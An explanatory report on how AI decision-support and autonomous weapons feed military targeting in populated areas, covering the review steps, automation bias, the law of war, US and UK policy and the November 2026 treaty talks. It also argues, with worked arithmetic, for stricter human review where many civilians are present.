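# Human oversight of AI-assisted targeting where many civilians are present

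## How AI-assisted targeting works and where people review it

AI-assisted targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to find, rank and recommend people, vehicles and buildings for attack. Armed forces use it because drones, satellites and phone intercepts produce more data than analysts can read, and because they want to move faster from detecting targets to attacking them. A person usually still has to approve each strike. Much of the debate is about how effective a check that approval is, whether it should be stricter where many civilians are near, and whether military personnel rely on the software more than its accuracy warrants.

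A nomination is a person, vehicle or building that someone puts forward as a possible target. A reviewer is anyone who must check or approve a nomination before an attack. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual that US commands follow when they choose targets, publicly describes in detail how nominations reach reviewers. The Pentagon has revised it since, most recently in April 2026, but according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the 2018 edition is still the latest that the public can read, so some details below may be out of date.

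### One building, from sensor to assessment

Suppose a force is fighting an armed group on the edge of a city. A four-storey building in a crowded district has a repair garage on the ground floor, flats above it and a school across the street. The armed group may be assembling rockets in the garage, or the garage may only be used for repairs.

Targeting starts with drone video, satellite images and phone intercepts. Software can place these on one map, transcribe calls and translate messages. An analyst can still open the original and ask for another drone pass, but the original only helps someone who can understand it. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, describes a fictional strike in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. The analyst has the original text message on screen but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The machine translation contains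 the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency protocol. Airwars wrote the story to illustrate dangers, so it shows how a review could fail but is not evidence of how often that happens.

In the next step, detection, software compares new images with old ones and flags changes, such as trucks at the garage after midnight on nine nights out of fourteen. Unusual activity may not be military, and Airwars warns that such algorithms may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary variation. A garage with a new contract to service delivery vans would look much the same from the air. The analyst can watch the flagged footage and reject the flag, but it is much harder to notice what the software didn't flag, such as the hours of video in which children cut through the yard.

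Identification is the step of judging whether the trucks are connected to the enemy. Software can match a phone in the garage to its registered owner, count the owner's calls to known fighters and turn the result into a score. The fictional army in Airwars' account scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy, and its system classes everyone who scores 7 or above as a member. If the system displays the evidence behind a score, an analyst can check each call, post and camera sighting and reject the classification.

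Under the 2018 US doctrine, the building would by now have been formally nominated as a target and have an electronic folder for the intelligence and legal information about it. The commander may also ask intelligence agencies to vet it. The US Department of Defense intends vetting for targets that staff could easily mischaracterise or that may have both civilian and military uses, and a garage under flats seems to fit. Vetting is optional, and the manual advises against requiring it for every target because that strains the agencies. The agencies' answer does not limit the commander's authority to attack.

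A force can rarely strike every target on its list at once, so software can rank the nominations by expected military value, by how soon a target may move or by which weapons are in reach. A staff officer can move the garage up or down the list, but a system that prioritises targets still influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. For example, an officer who reads only the top twenty nominations will not consider the twenty-first.

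The legal check determines whether an attack on the building would comply with the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. US doctrine puts this check before the ranking but allows steps to overlap. Software can compare the building's coordinates with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The school across the street should be on the list, but a clinic that a doctor opened last month in a second-floor flat probably isn't, and someone with local knowledge would have to add it.

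The collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the civilian harm that the planned strike would cause. Software can model the blast and estimate how many people are in the flats at a given hour. If it counts residents by counting phones, it misses small children. Trained staff can question those inputs, and they can change the estimate by changing the plan, for example by using a smaller bomb or striking at a different time of day. The US Department of Defense does not allow the casualty figure alone to settle the decision, and it refers strikes to the Secretary of Defense or the President if the expected collateral damage exceeds set criteria. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computational models can nonetheless displace the contextual judgement that a lawful decision needs.

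At the approval step, software may draft the briefing and recommend a weapon. For planned US operations, the commander approves, rejects or amends a whole prioritised list, normally after hearing a summary. Despite having the most authority, the commander may therefore see less detail than anyone else involved, perhaps a single line about a garage when the first analyst watched hours of video. The commander can still remove the garage from the list or send the entry back with a question.

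People keep moving around the district between approval and impact. Software can keep the camera on the building and guide the weapon to it. The crew and anyone else watching the feed can see people arrive, and can call off the attack at least until the weapon is released. Afterwards, software can compare images from before and after the strike. These show a collapsed roof clearly but not how many people are under it, so someone has to seek reports from the ground. The assessment comes too late for the residents, but if it turns out the crates held brake pads, analysts can withdraw other target nominations that rest on the same source.

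The process described so far is for planned targets. For targets that appear unexpectedly, US forces use a faster process called dynamic targeting. The same general standards apply, but staff may know less about the target before they attack it. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the manual allows for "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Staff could use either process for the garage, depending on whether anyone expects the trucks to leave tonight.

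### Approving a strike and supervising a weapon

The software in this example is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. The Maven Smart System belongs in this category. The US military uses it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives nearly the same definition in its *Frequently asked questions*.

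Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The safeguards therefore differ. Designers and commanders can restrict an autonomous weapon's types of target, area and duration of operation before launch, and can give an operator a switch to stop it. Safe use of decision support depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

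When each strike needs a reviewer's approval, a reviewer who is distracted or unsure and does nothing prevents the strike. If an operator instead supervises a system that acts unless stopped, the same inaction lets the attack go ahead. Supervision also moves the main judgement earlier. An operator might activate a weapon at seven in the morning after seeing an empty street that is full of schoolchildren by eight. Blanchard and Bruun raise the general concern that an assessment made before activation can become obsolete in a changing environment.

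The same equipment can work as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is set up and used. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires at the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software to fire control, so that it can cue a weapon automatically for the user. Blanchard and Bruun argue that if operators merely pass recommendations along, a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon. Dorsey and Bo (2025) raise a similar concern in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, using a case study of reported Israeli practice. They dispute that these systems merely assist, because the systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and so can constrain the human role without removing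 the human.

US policy may be moving from human approval towards human supervision. In the April 2026 revision, Bloomberg reported, the Pentagon describes humans as initiating actions now and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true if the revision is describing future systems and the official current ones. The terms are also unsettled. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing US definitions rather than replacing them.

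### The degree of oversight

Knowing that a person approves each strike is not enough to know how much that person can do. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, lists the official British phrase "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but neither phrase defines how much oversight, judgment or care is appropriate.

The degree of oversight depends on how much time, independent information, rank and power to refuse the reviewers have. Time means the minutes a reviewer can actually spend on the evidence for each nomination. Independent information means evidence that did not come from the system under review. Several items on a screen can look independent when they share one origin. If the risk score and the chart of contacts both depend on the same phone registration, and the phone has changed hands, a reviewer who opens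 both still has no independent evidence of who is using the phone. Rank determines whether the reviewer can hold up an operation, order another drone pass or reach a commander. Power to refuse depends on whether a refusal stops the strike and what consequences the reviewer faces for refusing.

A force can require approval for every strike while all four are weak. Airwars' analyst has three minutes, scrolls through machine-translated captions with no practical way to verify them, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. Command quickly signs off. A similar analyst reviewing the garage might be a junior officer who cannot delay the aircraft. Refusing might require a written justification while approving takes one click, and a superior might be able to overrule the refusal anyway. If the officer approves the strike, the log will accurately record that a human reviewed and approved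 the nomination.

Strength in one part of the review does not make up for weakness in another. Giving a reviewer half an hour does little to help them catch an error if they have only the same screen to check. A general with full power to refuse a strike has little reason to do so if the summary doesn't mention that there are flats at the target site.

### Relying on the software too much or too little

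Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It includes following wrong advice and missing things because the system did not flag them. For example, the software might label a garage a rocket workshop with high confidence. The analyst can see on the video that men are unloading tyres there, but assumes the system has other information and confirms the label. Blanchard and Bruun think the danger grows with speed, since a faster cycle leaves analysts less time to raise their doubts.

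The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting or discounting automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the software estimates that about forty people sleep in the flats. Because it miscounted the people in a different building last week, the officer in charge ignores this estimate and keeps an older one, made by hand, that the upper floors are empty. The strike then goes ahead based on the less accurate estimate. Whether distrusting the software protects civilians depends on what it recommended.

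Both definitions depend on accuracy, so an approval rate alone cannot reveal either error. If a system is right about 90 of 100 nominations, a reviewer who finds the ten mistakes approves 90. A reviewer who rejects ten at random also approves 90, but on average nine of those approvals are mistakes. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to establish which nominations were wrong.

### What makes a populated area hard

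Civilian presence includes both the number of civilians in the area an attack could affect and how closely they are mixed with military targets. Blanchard and Bruun list features of an environment that affect how well a system performs and how well its user can foresee the risk, including whether the place is known in advance, whether it is observable, how cluttered it is, and whether it is static or changing. A crowded district can cause problems in all these respects. AI systems are also prone to fail in settings unlike those they were designed for, so a system tested on vehicles in open country may not work in a street market.

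Drone video gives a limited view of a target. A drone above a garage, for example, records the roof, part of the yard and one side of the street. Seeing nobody at the windows is weak evidence that nobody is home, because an empty building and a full one with the curtains drawn may look identical on a screen. Neither the software nor the reviewer can recover what the camera didn't record, and a second reviewer watching the same feed has the same limitation.

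A building can have several uses. A garage could repair vans by day and hold rockets at night while families live upstairs. Software that gives each building one label hides this, and a reviewer who sees only the label won't know to ask about the other floors.

Estimates of how many civilians are near a target go out of date as people move. An estimate made mid-morning, when children are in class, is wrong by the time school ends. Neighbours may run towards the building after a first explosion, so a second strike needs an updated estimate.

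Finally, fighters may look like civilians. They may wear no uniform, drive the same pickups as everyone else and live with their families. Calls from their relatives then appear in the data as contact with the enemy. In Airwars' story, the software classes four people loading a truck as military-aged males from their size and gait, but most civilian men doing the same work would also fit that description. The suspect's score also rests partly on three sightings near a large enemy base within a few weeks, though a baker who passes the gate on the way to work would be seen there more often than that in one week.

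## What law and military rules require when civilians are near

The law of war gives an attacker several duties towards civilians near a target. Most come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that more than 170 states have joined. The treaty does not specify how many people must review a strike, what rank they must hold or the minimum time a check must take. Armed forces have settled some of these questions with their own rules about who may approve which strikes. Diplomats have spent more than a decade on a separate agreement about autonomous weapons, but their definitions leave out most decision-support software.

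### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Under Article 52, an object is military if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A garage where men assemble rockets meets both conditions. If the rocket crew left last week and the owner is repairing vans again, the garage probably meets neither, even if last month's evidence was good. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a mechanic who once changed a fighter's tyres is still protected.

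Articles 50 and 52 also cover cases of doubt. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and if it is unclear whether a home, school or other normally civilian place is being used for military purposes, the attacker must assume it isn't. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt. A score of 7 out of 10 therefore doesn't settle whether a resident is a lawful target, and a force that classes everyone above 7 as an enemy has decided for itself how much doubt to accept. States interpret the rule differently. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information, and doesn't override the commander's duty to protect their own troops.

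The proportionality rule in Article 51 bans an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Because the comparison uses expectations from before the attack, a strike may be lawful even if it kills twenty people whom nobody could have known about. For the same reason, killing no one may not make a reckless strike lawful. The article gives no formula for weighing rockets against lives, so two reasonable commanders could disagree about the garage even with identical facts. Article 51 also forbids bombing several separate military targets in a town as though they were one large target, which is one of the few rules in the treaty that apply specifically where civilians are concentrated.

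Article 57 sets out precautions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which arguably covers compiling a target list as well as dropping a bomb. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and if several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must warn civilians of attacks that may affect them unless circumstances don't permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. If schoolchildren gather outside the garage while the aircraft is on its way, attackers can't rely on an approval given an hour earlier.

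The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The treaty is less clear about who must cancel an attack. The United Kingdom declared in 1998 that the duty to cancel extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. On that reading, an analyst who sees the children but has no way to stop the strike has no legal duty to stop it, although the commander still does. The power to refuse, one of the four parts of the degree of oversight, therefore also affects who is legally responsible.

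### What is feasible, and which states the duties bind

"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The United Kingdom adopted that wording when it ratified the treaty, and a 1996 protocol on landmines, which the United States has joined, contains nearly the same words. Another drone pass over the garage is feasible if the aircraft has fuel and the trucks will be there tomorrow, but it may not be if a crew is about to launch. Lawyers judge the decision on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time, not on what investigators found afterward.

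A harder question, which the treaty doesn't expressly answer, is whether a force can make careful checking infeasible by its own choices. If it assigns five reviewers to five hundred nominations a day, none of them can practicably spend an hour on the garage, but only because the force assigned so few reviewers.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of targeting software into stages. First, a force decides which class of people or objects it may lawfully attack, such as the active members of an armed group. It then chooses how to sort people into that class, for example by having soldiers meet them in person, having analysts work through files, or using partly automated software. Next, it chooses the features to sort by. Finally, it classifies individuals and locates them. Wolf argues that precautions apply at every stage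 and that the system's operator cannot control some of them, though the operator's oversight remains essential. Most earlier legal writing concentrated on the operator's time, knowledge and biases.

This matters for the garage because some errors are much easier to prevent early. If developers choose "frequent calls to known fighters" as a feature, the software will flag fighters' mothers. Developers with three months could have tested the feature on known civilians before anyone used it, while a reviewer with three minutes might catch one such case. If verification includes that earlier testing, a shortage of time during the review doesn't excuse skipping it.

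Several states whose forces matter here, including the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey, have not joined Additional Protocol I. Customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, fills much of the gap. Distinction, proportionality and the basic precautions are widely accepted as custom. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary too, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. Custom is important in wars against armed groups because Additional Protocol I mainly covers wars between states, so a strike on an armed group's garage would often fall outside it.

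The presumption of civilian status is less clearly part of customary law. The Pentagon used to deny that it was. In 2023 it revised its law of war manual, which now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The change brought US policy closer to Articles 50 and 52, though the word "indicates" leaves open how strong the information must be.

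### Do more civilians mean more review?

These duties do not specify a level of human oversight, but they require an attacker to find out more when more civilians are present. An attacker must learn more before striking the garage in the crowded district, for example, than before striking an identical garage alone on a plain.

Before striking a suspected rocket workshop on a plain, the attacker has to establish that it is one. This is harder in a populated district, where trucks at midnight have more innocent explanations, and the attacker also has to find out which floors the fighters use. Assessing proportionality takes almost no work on the plain if nobody else is there. In the district, staff need to know how many people sleep upstairs, when they go out and how the building would collapse. The choice of bomb and hour affects whether civilians survive, a warning may be necessary, and someone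 has to keep watching the street until impact.

Of the three main duties here, only the duty to verify is limited to what is "feasible". The ban on excessive harm and the presumption in cases of doubt still apply when verification isn't feasible, as may happen in a dense district under enemy control where a force can't send anyone to knock on doors. If the force can't practicably find out whether the garage holds rockets, and substantial doubt remains, the lawful response is to wait or not to attack, rather than to attack on thinner evidence.

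Civilian presence is a reason to add checks, but targets must also be verified carefully where civilians are few or absent. The principle of distinction protects one farmer on an empty plain as fully as a street full of families. The farmer may even be more likely to be misidentified, if analysts assume that anyone out there at night must be a fighter.

The law supports more verification and more careful weighing where many civilians are near, but it supports more human review only to the extent that people do those jobs better or that the judgement has to be theirs. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reported that the UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and tracking can help weapons hit military targets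 more accurately, with less risk to civilians. Both could be right about different tasks. Software might measure the distance from the garage to the school better than a tired analyst, but measurement can't settle whether forty lives are excessive for a dozen rockets.

### Collateral damage estimates and who may approve a strike

Armed forces have gone further than the treaty by tying the review process to the expected civilian harm. The US military's method for estimating collateral damage, published in a 2012 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, has five levels. At level 1, staff confirm what the target is and check whether anything civilian lies within the widest danger area of the weapons they might use. At level 2 they consider the target's size and the general type of weapon, at level 3 the particular warhead and fuse, and at level 4 details such as the construction of neighbouring buildings.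 They can stop at any of these levels if they find nothing civilian inside the danger area. If they reach level 5, they estimate casualties using figures for how many people usually occupy each kind of building by day and by night.

The workshop on the plain might need only level 1, but the garage would need level 5 because no choice of fuse would keep the flats outside the danger area. The method requires more analysis when civilians are closer, whether or not software does some of it.

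The 2012 method, however, leaves out people whose presence staff can't reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It also leaves out secondary explosions, which a garage full of rocket fuel could well produce. An officer who reads only the final number may not know about these omissions.

The expected number of casualties can also decide who has to approve a strike. Before and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air commanders needed approval from the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. Staff may have dropped or redesigned the worst proposals before sending them up, but the approvals show that sending a decision to a higher rank doesn't by itself produce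 refusals. The 2018 US manual still provides for such referrals, though commands generally keep their current thresholds secret. Reports from Gaza describe pre-set casualty limits there as well.

A casualty threshold is easy to apply, but a strike that falls below it can still be disproportionate. Nine expected civilian deaths might be excessive for a single lookout, even if the local commander may approve anything below ten. The threshold also depends on an accurate estimate. Suppose the software counts phones and finds eight people in the flats, but five small children without phones also live there. The real figure is thirteen, so the decision should go to a senior commander, who has the most authority to question the estimate. Because of the undercount, the local commander can approve the strike without that review.

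The Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine adds material on reducing civilian harm, according to Bloomberg. The revision also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. Because the revision is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the levels or the approval criteria have changed.

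### US Directive 3000.09

The best-known US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks can count as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" can't. By the same logic, a drone that an operator sends into the district to hit any pickup with a gun on the back would count as autonomous, because the drone would select the pickup.

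The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to many news reports, the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. "Human judgment" refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require a person to control it by hand. US officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and Tan lists what it depends on: the weapon's function, the time available, the environment and the ways the weapon might fail. Near flats, a commander could cite the environment as a reason for much stricter review, or the lack of time as a reason for less. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording of the 2012 version instead of clarifying it.

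The directive is more exact about approving weapons than about approving strikes. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before forces field them. Before development, they check, among other things, whether the design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets". A previously approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its intended environment or targets take it outside the original approval. Moving a weapon from the open sea to city streets would presumably qualify, and this review requirement is the closest the directive comes to a stricter rule for populated places. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles don't need the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive it if there is an urgent military need, though Congress now requires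 notice of any waiver.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. Public reports don't make clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain its reasons, but the notice need not be public.

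NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as an obscure document that had become the centre of a Washington argument over whether the safeguards on AI in bombing are adequate. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon has moved to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that it took coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI company, when the firm refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers can no longer set their own limits, limits on military AI will depend more on the law of war and on whatever the revised directive contains.

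### British policy

The British Ministry of Defence has had a similarly flexible standard since 2022. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and leaves commanders and designers to assess the context. This allows closer review in a city but doesn't set a minimum.

The Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces, is the British project most likely to change how strikes are approved. The government announced in mid-2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on the network and have it working in 2027. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a threat, and a jet, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. The announcement focused on speed and connection, and set no standard for how much time or extra evidence a reviewer should have when civilians are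 near the target.

### Where states and critics disagree

The ICRC's position is the one most directly tied to whether civilians are present. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Since 2021, its recommended restrictions have included using the weapons it would still allow only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This would keep them out of populated areas altogether, which is stricter than asking for more review.

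The ICRC's reason is that users may be unable to predict or limit what an autonomous weapon does, which makes it hard to comply with the rules that protect civilians. The US government doesn't support a ban and says automation may improve accuracy. They disagree partly about what kind of evidence would be reassuring. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still fail on a particular street for reasons its operator couldn't foresee. Someone who cares mainly about total casualties might accept that weapon. But a commander who has to judge whether a specific attack would cause excessive harm needs to know how the weapon will behave in that attack, and its average performance is of limited help in predicting this.

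Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In Human Rights Watch's statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they called on states to negotiate it within a year. They argued that some states had for years used the need for consensus to block progress. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control.

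According to Wolf, Israel responded to press reports about its decision-support software by arguing that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets the same way they would without AI. This is a good answer if the verification is independent and reviewers have as much time for each nominated target as before. But the same procedure can be a weaker check if the software nominates many more targets for the same staff to review, or if reviewers check its output against the data it came from. The legal argument can't settle the factual dispute over which of these describes Israeli practice.

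### What the November 2026 conference decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

A group of governmental experts brought a text to the review conference in Geneva on 16 to 20 November 2026. They had agreed on elements for a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. Their 2025 drafts called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, with limits on the types of target a weapon could engage and on where and for how long it could operate. That wording is about as flexible as the US directive.

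The talks ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not authorize them to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

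Press accounts differ on how much to blame Russia for the slow talks. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian and the Associated Press, said in its headline that Russia had blocked an agreement, but added that the United States didn't support binding rules either. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding rules that about 100 countries wanted. So although Russia seems to have done most to slow the talks, its agreement alone might not have produced a treaty.

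The ICRC cited 163 states that had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument, while about 100 countries want the rules to be legally binding. Some observers and former military officials think supporters should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single state could block them. They could probably finish sooner that way, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join.

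### Which rules reach decision-support systems

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to the software that nominated the garage. Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and participants in the UN discussions define these weapons in nearly the same way, and their definitions exclude a system if an officer approves the strike. A force could therefore avoid the treaty's limits by adding an approval button, even if the officer pressing it has seconds to decide and sees only the software's summary. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because, as Anews noted, public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

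Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to leave out a program that sends a ranked list to a commander's screen. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising selected ones. So the directive would cover ranking software built into an armed drone, but might not cover similar software in a headquarters. Tan finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would belong. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes treating the whole software-run chain from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

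Even with that change, the chain would presumably count as semi-autonomous and still not need the senior review, as long as a person selected each target. But the change would bring it under the directive's requirements for realistic testing, operator training and an interface that operators can readily understand. For the garage, someone might have to test the software in a crowded district before analysts there relied on it.

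The wider agreements that cover decision support are weak. The United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. It expressly includes decision-support systems but isn't legally binding. Additional Protocol I requires its members to review whether new weapons, means or methods of warfare would be lawful to use, but lawyers disagree about whether targeting software counts as any of these.

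The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution don't depend on that classification. They apply to people who plan or decide on attacks, whatever tools they use. An officer who approves the strike on the garage must do everything feasible to verify the target, even if no rule regulates the software that recommended it. But no binding international standard specifies how much time, independent information or authority that verification requires.

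## The reasoning for stricter review where civilians are many

Since the law doesn't settle how much review a strike needs, the case for stricter review in populated areas depends on how often target nominations there are wrong, how much harm the errors cause, and whether reviewers would catch them. Two examples with hypothetical numbers illustrate the first two points.

### When fighters are few, most flags can be wrong

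Suppose a classifier, software that sorts people into categories, flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians as enemy fighters. An army runs it on 10,000 people. If one in ten is a fighter, the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 fighters and 90 of the 9,000 civilians, so about 9% of its flags are wrong.

If only one in 200 is a fighter, there are 50 fighters and 9,950 civilians. The classifier now flags 45 fighters and about 100 civilians, so about 69% of its flags are wrong, although the software is the same.

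If software wrongly flags 1% of civilians, that 1% is a share of all civilians, not of the people flagged. Reviewers see only the people flagged, so an accuracy figure from testing is of little use to them unless they also know roughly what share of the population are fighters. In a district under enemy control, nobody may know that.

The same arithmetic applies to vehicles. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), law professor Charles Trumbull imagines an autonomous weapon that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it came across 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it would attack 99 armoured vehicles and one bus. With 10 armoured vehicles and 200 buses, it would attack about 10 armoured vehicles and 20 buses.

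The classifier example is simpler than real targeting. An army that scores only people already under suspicion starts with a higher share of fighters, so it gets fewer wrong flags. But the error rate may not stay at 1% in a district where fighters dress and drive like everyone else. If it rises to 2%, the share of wrong flags in the one-in-200 case rises from 69% to about 82%.

### How many people one strike reaches

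A weapon that can kill or injure anyone within 30 metres endangers an area of about 2,800 square metres. In a city district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains about 14 people on average, and in countryside with 100 per square kilometre it contains about 0.3. Mistaking a repair garage for a rocket workshop therefore endangers about fifty times as many bystanders in the city. Gillard (2018) notes that fighting increasingly takes place in densely populated areas, which makes the rules on proportionality and precautions more important for protecting civilians.

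The choice of weapon matters a lot because the area a weapon affects grows with the square of its radius. A weapon with half the radius would reach three or four people in the city instead of 14, so using a smaller bomb will sometimes protect more civilians than adding another reviewer.

Average population density can mislead, since people move around and are unevenly spread across a district. Walls can shield people from a blast or collapse on them. Harm can also extend far beyond the expected blast radius. An Israeli military official told The Jerusalem Post that the army had learned lessons from a May 2021 strike in which a tunnel under a residence collapsed unexpectedly and large numbers of civilians died.

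### When review pays

An extra check is worth making if

p × c × H > D + R

where *p* is the chance that the nomination is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *H* is the harm avoided by catching it. On the other side, *D* is the cost of the delay and *R* is the cost of valid targets that the check wrongly rejects. A nomination counts as wrong here if the target isn't military, or if it is but the planned strike would cause excessive civilian harm.

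More civilians nearby almost always increase *H*. They also raise *p* if fighters make up a smaller share of the people there or are harder to tell apart from everyone else. *R* tends to fall as *p* rises, because there are fewer valid targets to lose. Suppose the check wrongly rejects one valid target in ten. If 9% of nominations are wrong, 100 nominations include 91 valid ones, and the check rejects about nine of them. If 69% are wrong, it rejects about three valid ones. *D* could rise or fall, depending on what the fighters are about to do.

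The chance of catching an error, *c*, may well be lower in a crowded place, where cameras miss people indoors and ordinary traffic gives the reviewer far more to rule out. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a study of errors in US counterterrorism strikes, separates misidentified targets, undetected civilians, secondary explosions and civilians who entered the area after the weapon's release. A review before launch could catch the first kind, and perhaps the second and third if the reviewer looked for them, but it could not catch the last.

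The argument can hold even if *c* is lower in the city. If the check catches half of all errors in both examples, it spares about 0.06 people per nomination from exposure to a mistaken strike in the countryside, where 9% of nominations are wrong, and about five in the city, where 69% are wrong. These figures count the flagged person as well as the bystanders. If the check catches only one error in ten in the city, it still spares about one person per nomination, more than fifteen times the rural figure. The gap is this large partly because the examples assume that fighters are rare in the city and common in the countryside, which may not be true in a real war.

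But if *c* is zero, the left side is zero however many people live nearby. An extra signature from someone who cannot find errors takes time without protecting anyone. The same is true of a check that finds only errors an earlier check has already caught, so *c* has to measure what the extra check adds.

### Uncertainty, density and shared data

One could object that uncertainty, rather than the number of civilians, should trigger stricter review. An army may have watched a headquarters in a city for months and intercepted orders from inside it, so its identity is barely in doubt. A lone man digging beside an empty road at night might be planting a bomb or mending a drain. Checking identity more carefully would help the man much more than it would help anyone near the headquarters.

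Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give some support to this view. They reject one fixed threshold of certainty for all attacks and argue that attackers must assess uncertainty case by case. They also accept that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt.
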